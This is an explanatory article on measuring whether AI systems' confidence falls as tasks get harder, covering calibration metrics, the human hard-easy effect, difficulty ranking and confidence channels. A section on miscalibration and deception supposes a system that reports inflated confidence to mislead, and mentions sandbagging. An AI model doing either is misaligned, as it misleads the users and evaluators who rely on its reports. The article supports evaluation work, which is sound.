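# AI confidence that does not fall as tasks get harder, as a warning sign

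## Why confidence should fall as tasks get harder

An AI system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right or its task succeeding. The system may express this in words or as a number, or it may appear only in internal scores, such as the probability a language model assigns to the answer it picks. Users need it to decide which outputs to act on and which to check. Errors become more common as tasks get harder, so confidence has to fall as well to be useful for those decisions. Evaluators therefore treat confidence that stays high while accuracy falls as a warning sign.

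*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) reports a clear case of confidence staying high as a task got harder. Five small vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) had to name the object marked with a red box in each of 1,000 photographs, choosing from four options. Fauzan and Surya then added synthetic fog in eight steps, from a visibility of 250 metres down to about two. In the thickest fog, four of the models did no better than chance (25%). These four had been confident on clear images, and their mean stated confidence in the fog was still between 61% and 100%. For the model at 100%, stated confidence cannot have fallen. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, and its internal confidence did follow its accuracy. All five have between two and five billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result provides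 little evidence about how often large models behave this way.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system that gives its answer an 80% chance of being right has a confidence of 0.8 in that answer. Checking whether such figures are accurate takes many answers, and the usual standard is calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) calls a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the judge gave them. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

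Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same set of tasks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models that averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, so their overconfidence was 9 points. Because this is a difference of two averages, excess confidence in one place can cancel a shortfall in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps by bin size:

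ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, while its overconfidence is 0.07.

Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. If two successes have confidences of 90% and 70% and two failures have 80% and 50%, the success ranks higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

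A system can be perfect on either calibration or discrimination and still fail on the other. Suppose a system attempts 100 easy tasks and gets 90 right, then 100 hard tasks and gets 50 right. The table shows scores for four ways the system might state its confidence, counting ties as half in AUROC.

| Confidence on easy / hard tasks | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
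| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 90% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 99% / 95% | 27 points | 0.27 | 0.74 |

A constant confidence of 70% scores perfectly on overconfidence and ECE, so an evaluator who looked only at those two metrics would pass it, even though it is 20 points too low on every easy task and 20 points too high on every hard one. Confidence of 99% and 95% ranks the tasks in the same order as 90% and 50%, so it discriminates equally well, but it is useless as a probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that any recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence figures does not change AUROC.

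Measurements also show that equally well-calibrated signals can differ in resolution, the degree to which a signal sorts answers into groups with different success rates. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, internal confidence and a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour. All three had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04, with no reliable difference between them, but the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.

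Confidence can fall as it should when questions get harder and still not discriminate between right and wrong answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions and scored a confidence signal that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. The signal had perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83, but it carried no information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

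### Harder for the system, not for people

Tasks can be grouped into tiers of similar difficulty, ranked by something other than the confidence being tested. If a system is calibrated within every tier, its mean confidence equals its accuracy in each, so confidence falls from one tier to the next by as much as accuracy does. A system has flat confidence if its confidence stays level or rises across the tiers while its accuracy falls, which means it is not calibrated in every tier.

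Confidence should fall when the system's own chance of success falls. A model that solves 99% of school arithmetic problems and 99% of olympiad problems should be equally confident on both, even though people find the olympiad problems much harder. Difficulty for people is also only a rough guide to difficulty for models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, estimated the difficulty of competition mathematics problems from the share of eight language models that failed them, then compared this with difficulty ratings derived from people. The rank correlation was 0.35 on one set of 500 problems and 0.54 on another.

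Difficulty for other models is also an imperfect guide to a model's chance of success, and so is a single correct answer. In one example from Bao and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B correctly answered a problem that three quarters of the reference models got wrong. But when they gave it the same problem in seven other forms with the same meaning, it got only two right. Its chance of success was evidently much lower than the one correct answer suggested, so high confidence in that answer would have been a mistake.

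A task can get harder for a system in three ways. It can become more demanding, as when a logic puzzle gains extra constraints. It can become less familiar, when the input differs from the system's training data. Thick fog in a photograph probably does both, since it makes the image unusual and removes information. Or the outcome can be further away, in time or in number of steps. For example, a system that has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time.

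The distance of a predicted event should lower confidence only as far as it lowers the chance of being right, and a little evidence from people fits this. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a final report to the US Navy on research from 1980 to 1983, describes three experiments in which people predicted elections, sports results and other events of the coming month. Their confidence followed almost exactly the same pattern as it did for past facts of equal difficulty. The experiments did not test forecasts of events years away.

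### The hard-easy effect in people

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied people's tendency to adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. In the typical experiment, a volunteer reads a question with two possible answers, such as "Is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?", picks one, and gives a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported a pattern called the hard-easy effect, in which people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident where they got more.

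In 16 experiments described in the 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, a span of 49 points, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, a span of 21. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people did lower their confidence quite reliably on harder material, but by less than half as much as their accuracy fell. Part of this shortfall was unavoidable, because the confidence scale went no lower than 50%. To check that they had not created the effect by dividing one long test into hard and easy items afterwards, the experimenters gave a hard 50-item test to 48 new people and an easy one to 45 others. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

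Perceptronics describes a test of eight academic experts in confidence assessment on 500 general knowledge items. They were not overconfident on average, with confidence slightly below their accuracy. But they were no more sensitive than untrained people to differences in how much they knew. They had lowered their confidence across the board without making it track their knowledge any better.

Later work traced much of the hard-easy effect to statistics. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalysed data from three studies. People appeared underconfident when the analysis looked at their confidence for each level of objective probability, but overconfident when it looked at their accuracy for each level of confidence. The paper then reproduced both biases with a model in which people report a true judgement plus random error.

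Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, separated several sources of the hard-easy effect. One is the limits of the confidence scale. A person whose true judgement is 50% can err only upwards, and a person at 100% only downwards, so random error alone raises reported confidence on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. Another is error in measuring accuracy. Because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, this error affects both the ranking of difficulty and, with its sign reversed, the overconfidence score. In their example, four groups all have true confidence and true accuracy of 75%. If measured accuracy comes out at 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the "hard" groups look overconfident by 5 points and the "easy" ones underconfident by 5, though no group is biased. Correcting for these two sources almost eliminated the effect in the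 two-alternative general knowledge studies they reviewed.

Harvey (1997) disputed the statistical account, objecting that its proponents seemed to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had been trying to explain, and judged that no single theory covered the many influences on confidence. Juslin and colleagues themselves accepted that one kind of regression is more than an artefact. In this kind, confidence and accuracy are only loosely related, and groups with low accuracy will be overconfident in repeated tests.

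The dispute matters less to someone checking an AI system than it did to psychologists, who wanted to know whether the mind contains a bias. Evaluators still need to remove errors in measured accuracy, because the system didn't cause them. But if confidence is so noisy that it barely changes with difficulty, users cannot rely on it, whether or not the noise counts as a bias. A modest amount of reporting error also seems unlikely to make a model almost certain while it guesses among four options.

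*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three of ten questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges contain it less than half the time. As tasks get harder, overestimation increases but overplacement decreases, so people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks yet expect to lose to others. In one study, the average participant estimated a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on Amazonian plants.

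Moore and Healy explain overestimation on hard tasks without assuming any irrationality. After a quiz a person has a prior expectation and a noisy feeling of how it went, and the best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × feeling

The weight w that a student gives to her prior expectation lies between 0 and 1. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, w is 0.5, and her feeling about how she did happens to be accurate. If she scored 3, she will guess 4, and if she scored 9, she will guess 7. She overestimates after the hard quiz and underestimates after the easy one because she gives some weight to what she expected. As the feeling gets noisier, w rises. When the feeling carries no information, w is 1 and she guesses 5 after every quiz, so her confidence stays flat however hard the quiz was.

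Michael and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, and their data fit it. The 11 models were overconfident on law-school logic questions, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and, with one exception, underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. The pattern held in LifeEval, a test they built to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question fixed. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three earlier models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Confidence figures like these don't measure overplacement, and they measure overestimation and overprecision together, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right.

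### Miscalibration and deception

A system whose confidence stays flat as tasks get harder may be miscalibrated or deceptive. A miscalibrated system has no better figure to give, because its estimate of its own chances is wrong or because its method of producing a confidence figure does not use the information it has. A deceptive system has a lower estimate but reports a higher one in order to mislead. A plot of confidence and accuracy against difficulty can look identical in the two cases, and accuracy itself may be misleading if the system is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

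The fog experiment shows that the confidence curve alone can't establish whether a model has misjudged its chances. Internal confidence stayed high along with stated confidence, averaging between 68% and 84% in the four models that were guessing, which is what one would expect if they had misjudged their chances. But Fauzan and Surya also ran the questions with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The models moved to that option as accuracy fell, slightly before it had dropped halfway to chance. So the models had some internal signal that the image was unreadable, but their confidence did not reflect it.

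Other experiments are just as open to both readings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The ratings identified the hardest problems, but among the rest they barely tracked the models' own success. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence computed from internal scores. In 20 of 29 models the two agreed better on easier tasks, although the pooled trend across tasks was not statistically reliable. A gap between them on hard tasks could come from concealment or from training. Michael and colleagues point out that if human raters prefer confident assurance, training on their ratings may teach a model to state more confidence, with no aim of misleading anyone.

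## Ranking tasks by difficulty

To check for flat confidence, an evaluator first sorts tasks into difficulty tiers. Sorting them by the model's own confidence would make mean confidence fall from tier to tier, however badly it matched the model's results. Sorting them by the same answers the evaluator will later score would also distort the check, because lucky successes would go into the easy tier and unlucky failures into the hard one, making any model look overconfident on hard tasks.

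Evaluators have five main ways to rank tasks by difficulty: people's difficulty ratings, the time a skilled person needs, other models' pass rates, difficulty built into the tasks by design, and the tested model's own ratings.

### Human ratings and human time

Human difficulty ratings are easy to obtain, since many benchmarks come with a school grade or an expert label, but they are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. On a set of school science questions, expert ratings and grade levels correlated only weakly with these estimates. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, most human measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with them. The number of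 reasoning steps in a solution was not a consistent guide either, with a correlation of 0.49 on school arithmetic and −0.08 on competition mathematics.

Human difficulty labels can match models' average performance but fail to predict their performance on particular topics. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, a 2026 test of everyday knowledge, found that models' average accuracy on French trivia fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones, as the labels would suggest. On the six topics where models did worst, five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, but the models stayed near chance at every level because their difficulty was with the topic, which the labels did not measure.

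Another possible measure of difficulty is disagreement among annotators, on the theory that a question is hard if people cannot agree on the answer. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared human disagreement with several model-based measures, using 29 models. The measures were positively correlated, but a rise in one did not always come with a rise in another, so tiers built on human disagreement would not match tiers built on model failures.

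The time a skilled person needs for a task is a more objective measure of difficulty than a rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They found that human time predicted difficulty for AI well overall, but that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Human time also predicts difficulty better for some kinds of work than for others. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled user over two hours were hard for AI agents, but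 so were 44.4% of those that take under half an hour.

Human times are also less exact than they look. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that lengthened all the times by the same proportion would not change the ranking of tasks. Difficulty tiers would be more affected if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, as they may have, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

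### Pass rates of other models

The share of other models that fail a task is a more direct measure, provided the evaluator leaves the tested model out of the pool. Raw shares depend on which models happened to attempt which tasks, though. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each task (an "item") and the ability of each model together. Its two-parameter version is:

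P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. (It is a property of the item, unrelated to the discrimination that AUROC measures.)

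If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model with ability 0 has a sigmoid(−1.5), or 18%, chance of getting it right. The chance is 50% at ability 1 and sigmoid(1.5), or 82%, at ability 2. If a were only 0.5, the same three models would have chances of 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item would be much less useful for identifying the best model.

Because items vary in discrimination (a), ranking them by difficulty (b) alone can give the wrong order for a particular model. For example, a model with ability 0 has a 38% chance of success on an item with a = 0.5 and b = 1, but only 5% on an item with a = 2 and b = 1.5, so the item with the higher b is harder for it. For a model with ability 3, the order reverses, with a 73% chance on the first item and 95% on the second. It is therefore safer to build tiers from the predicted chance of success at the tested model's ability, with that ability estimated from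 a separate set of items.

Kordi and colleagues avoided the complication by using a simpler model in which every item has the same discrimination. That assumption can be badly wrong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting the safe response as correct, and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Researchers can also use the fitted model to flag a system that fails easy items while passing hard ones, which may indicate sandbagging.

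The method needs items that some models pass and others fail. If every model passes an item, the data put no lower limit on its difficulty, and if every model fails it, they put no upper limit on it. Small pools of models also give unstable estimates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 items on one benchmark that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

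Difficulty rankings based on pass rates carry over to some new models. Kordi and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family, which was not in their pool, and its accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. But a pool of older models can't show which tasks are hard for a much stronger model, because the older models may fail nearly every task that would separate easy from hard at its level. Errors in the answer key also distort the ranking. If the key is wrong for a task, good models all "fail" it, so it ends up in the hardest tier, where a model that is confident and right will look overconfident. Someone should check the key by hand, at least for the hardest tier.

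It also matters that the scale counts failures, because models can all give the same wrong answer. Low disagreement within a pool of models therefore does not mean a question is easy. Mickus and colleagues found that measures that used the correct answer almost always tracked human disagreement better than measures that ignored it, such as disagreement between models or their average uncertainty.

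### Difficulty set by design

An evaluator who writes the tasks can vary one feature and hold the rest constant, as the fog experiment did with visibility and LifeEval did with its questions. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of AI assistants, varied the number of actions in a reference solution. It gave eight models 120 tasks from six families and scaled task length from 0 for the shortest task in a family to 1 for the longest. The success rate fell by 43 percentage points from 0 to 1 on this scale (95% interval 29 to 58).

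Designing tasks to vary in a chosen feature gives the evaluator the most control, but that feature may not be what makes the tasks hard. *InteractiveWorld* states that its result is an association and does not prove that length causes failure. Its scale is also relative, so the longest task in one family could be easier than the shortest in another. An evaluator should therefore compare confidence within families before pooling them. A designed feature also stops tracking difficulty once models can handle it. For example, adding digits makes multiplication harder for a model working unaided, but not for one that can run a calculator.

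### The model's own rating

Asking the tested model to rate each task's difficulty takes almost no effort, but of the five scales, this one is the least independent of the model. If the model mistakes a hard problem for an easy one, it will probably rate the problem as easy and also be confident in its answer. The problem then goes into the easy tier, where high confidence is expected, so the ranking hides the error that the check is meant to find.

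*Wrong and More Confident*, a large experiment from August 2026, shows how weak such ratings can be. The economist Piyush Akimitsu gave 38 language models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. Each problem also had a second version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. Akimitsu asked for answers to each version with and without an explanation, five times each, which produced 45,402 scored responses. A separate model graded them, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The models got 58.7% of the original problems right on average, and the best got 83.4%.

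In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by the rating the model gave the problem's original version.

| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy on original | Accuracy with misleading passage | Original never solved in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
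| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

Accuracy was clearly lower only in the group rated hardest. It was about the same in the two easiest groups and only 7 or 8 points lower in the third. The overall correlation between difficulty rating and accuracy was −0.19. Models that rated the exam as harder on average did not do worse on it.

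The misleading passage lowered accuracy most on the problems the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points in the easiest group and 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu excluded them, the trend became smaller and the evidence for it weaker. The models also rated the misleading versions about 0.2 points easier than the originals, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). So tiers based on a model's own ratings would tend to put problems that mislead it among the easy ones.

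These ratings measure difficulty, not confidence, despite the paper's title. A model could rate a problem 8 out of 10 because most students would struggle with it, and still rightly expect to solve it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) dealt with both problems by having Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model from outside the test, rate each task twice, once for a typical language model and once for a college graduate. This restores the ratings' independence from the tested model, but their accuracy depends on the rater. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), ratings by an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, separated hard questions from easy ones by 0.03 to 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the dataset.

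For most purposes, it seems best to set difficulty by design and back it up with pass rates from a recent pool of models. Human ratings and the time people take are reasonable ways to pick candidate tasks, but the tested model's accuracy has to confirm the ranking.

### False alarms from a bad scale

Level confidence across difficulty tiers is correct when accuracy is also level, but an evaluator who trusts the difficulty labels may assume that accuracy falls and mistake the level confidence for a fault. Suppose a model has ability 5, the "hard" items have discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, and the "easy" items have the same a and b = −1. The model solves 99.8% of the hard items and 99.99% of the easy ones, so its confidence should barely move. A model with ability 0 would solve 18% of the hard items and 82% of the easy ones.

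Human difficulty can be a poor guide to which tasks strong recent models will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, included 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Aya Expanse 32B, an older model, solved 17.8% of these, compared with 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43, and a manual inspection found no single reason for its success. A confidence of 70% on those puzzles would nearly match its accuracy, but would alarm someone who expected it to fail.

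METR's tasks pose the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so an evaluator who sorted these into tiers of 2–8 minutes and 8–30 minutes should expect a model to be about equally confident in both. At the top of the scale, METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated the whole suite. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

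How the evaluator counts successes also affects how much accuracy appears to fall on harder tasks. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Counting any success as a pass would hide most of the fall in accuracy and make a model that rightly lowered its confidence on those tasks look underconfident.

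Flat confidence can also be right when accuracy is equally low at every difficulty level, as on the trivia topics where models scored near chance throughout. A model that reported 90% confidence on all of those questions would be badly wrong, but the evidence would be the gap between its confidence and its accuracy in every tier, since accuracy did not fall as the questions got harder.

### Checks before comparing confidence

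- **Accuracy falls across the tiers for the tested model.** If it does not, the tiers can't reveal flat confidence, whatever their labels say.
- **Topic and format are the same in every tier.** Otherwise the tiers may differ in familiarity more than in difficulty. Mixing four-option questions with open ones also changes how often a guess succeeds.
- **Each tier has enough tasks.** With 50 tasks per tier, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and even with 200 it is about 9. Repeated runs of the same task are a poor substitute for more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs all succeeded or all failed, where independent runs would have given about 60%.
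- **The answers have not leaked into training data.** A model that has memorised the answers to old, famous hard problems may be rightly confident about them. Akimitsu kept the economics problems private for this reason. Comparing two versions of the same problem also helps, because whatever the model remembers about the problem affects both.

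## Obtaining a confidence figure that means something

Once the tasks are sorted into tiers, an evaluator needs a confidence figure for each answer. Five kinds are in common use. They measure different things, and some need more access to the model than a commercial service gives.

| Channel | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write that answer | Token probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights |
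| Stated number | The figure the model writes when asked how sure it is | Text only |
| Hedging language | How doubtful phrases such as "probably" make the answer sound | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives the same answer again | Text only, with several runs per question |
| Probe on activations | How well a classifier predicts success from the model's internal state | Weights, and a set of marked answers |

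### What each channel measures

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a score (a logit) for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can convert the scores z of the option letters into probabilities:

P(option k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

If a model gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, its confidence in A is 61%. This is the probability that the model writes A, which may differ from the probability that A is right. If the model has just written out an argument ending "so the answer is A", the letter A is almost certain to follow, even if the argument is bad. In open-ended answers, the probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability is spread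 over the groups.

Many providers don't return token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that withhold them. Users of these services can only estimate confidence from the number a model states, the hedging in its wording, or the agreement between answers.

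Hedging is the hardest of these to use, because someone has to decide what number "it is likely that" stands for. It is also unreliable. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, reports that the doubt frontier models express largely fails to match their internal uncertainty. Telling a model in its instructions that it is good at self-assessment consistently reduced the mismatch.

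Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. It is imprecise for a single question. With ten samples and a true agreement rate of 70%, the standard error is 14 points. Averages over a difficulty tier are much more precise. But agreement only measures how stable the answers are, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer will still score high. Rewording the question between samples makes the test stricter.

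A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) whether an answer is right. The usual linear version is P(right) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, and w and b are learned in training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. When applied after the model had answered, the probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic, and a lower ECE, by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively. The ECE comparison favors the probes because Kale trained them on marked answers from the same datasets but did not adjust stated confidence in the same way. The AUROC gains are better evidence that the activations hold information missing from the stated number.

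Older findings on the best way to measure a model's confidence have not held up as general rules. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) are usually cited for the view that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though still too high.

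More recent comparisons give conflicting rankings of the channels. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B on four text-classification tasks and got an AUROC of 0.66 for stated confidence, 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.57 for agreement among four samples. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. An evaluator therefore has to compare the channels on the model and tasks in question.

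### Where a stated number comes from

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Gemma produces its stated confidence by altering its activations. They copied the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence one. This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. They conclude that the model assesses its answer as it finishes writing it, and retrieves that assessment when asked for a rating. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. So a gap between stated confidence and token probabilities is normal and not by itself a sign of concealment.

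Other experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence often leaves out information the model could have used. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, a probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right. But the direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has the information and fails to report it. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations are correlated and two probes at right angles can still give similar predictions.

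They also found that the form of the request mattered. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 would mean identical). When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the two were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This is a reason to try asking for the rating in a separate request, though models of this size may be a poor guide to larger ones.

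### Before or after the answer

Asking before the answer and asking after it are different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two probabilities as:

before = P(right | question)

after = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence before answering should be 60% every time. After answering, it can use what happened in the attempt, so it might give 90% to each of the six right answers and 15% to each of the four wrong ones, which still averages 60%. If both figures are calibrated, mean confidence in a difficulty tier should be the same before and after answering, so either can reveal flat confidence. But before answering, the model can't tell which attempts at the same problem will succeed, so evaluators should not mix the two figures or compare their AUROCs as if they measured the same skill.

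In practice, asking a model for its confidence after it answers usually works better than asking before. Kale tried both with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five open models. In nearly every setting, confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics, where errors can show up in the working. On long agent tasks, evaluators can also ask partway through.

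A model's stated confidence may also depend on whether an answer is presented as its own or as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers both ways and concluded that models are overconfident in the ones presented as their own. An evaluator who pastes an answer into a new conversation may therefore get a different figure from one who asks in the original conversation.

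### Stated and internal confidence in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered up to 200 questions on most of eight classification tasks and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The paper measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option, computed from logits. For two further tasks with free-text answers, it used semantic entropy over five samples.

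When averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, stated and internal confidence had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions, the mean correlation was only 0.135. Much of the higher figure came from mixing base models with instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests and scored higher on both kinds of confidence. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was zero.

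The effect of size also depended on instruction tuning. In base models, the two channels agreed better as size increased, because larger models used a wider range of stated figures. In instruction-tuned models, agreement levelled off or declined, because internal confidence was often close to 100% on everything and so varied little. Instruction tuning also worsened the calibration of stated confidence, with a mean ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for base models.

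The relation to difficulty was weak and uneven. The paper measured difficulty by accuracy, corrected for the number of options K:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

On this scale, 62.5% on four-option questions and 75% on two-option questions both count as 0.5. With only eight tasks, the trend towards better agreement on easier tasks had a slope of 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. Leaving out one task, which asked models to spot humorous misspellings of famous names, raised the slope to 1.07 and made it statistically significant. Models did badly on that task, but their stated and internal confidence agreed well, perhaps because both followed how familiar the spelling looked. The significant result is weak evidence for a trend, because the task was chosen for removal after the data had been seen.

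Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence but made it agree less with their internal confidence. An evaluator should therefore use the same prompt for every difficulty tier, then repeat the check with at least one other wording. The models tested are older and smaller than the current leading models, whose internal confidence outsiders usually cannot measure.

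### Saturation

A model's stated confidence is saturated when the model gives nearly every answer the same high figure, and it then cannot fall much as tasks get harder. Suppose a model gives only two figures, 95% and 60%, and gives 60% for one answer in ten on easy tasks and two in ten on hard tasks. Its use of the lower figure doubles, but its mean confidence falls only from 91.5% to 88%. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50% over the same tasks, confidence would look almost flat on a plot of the two.

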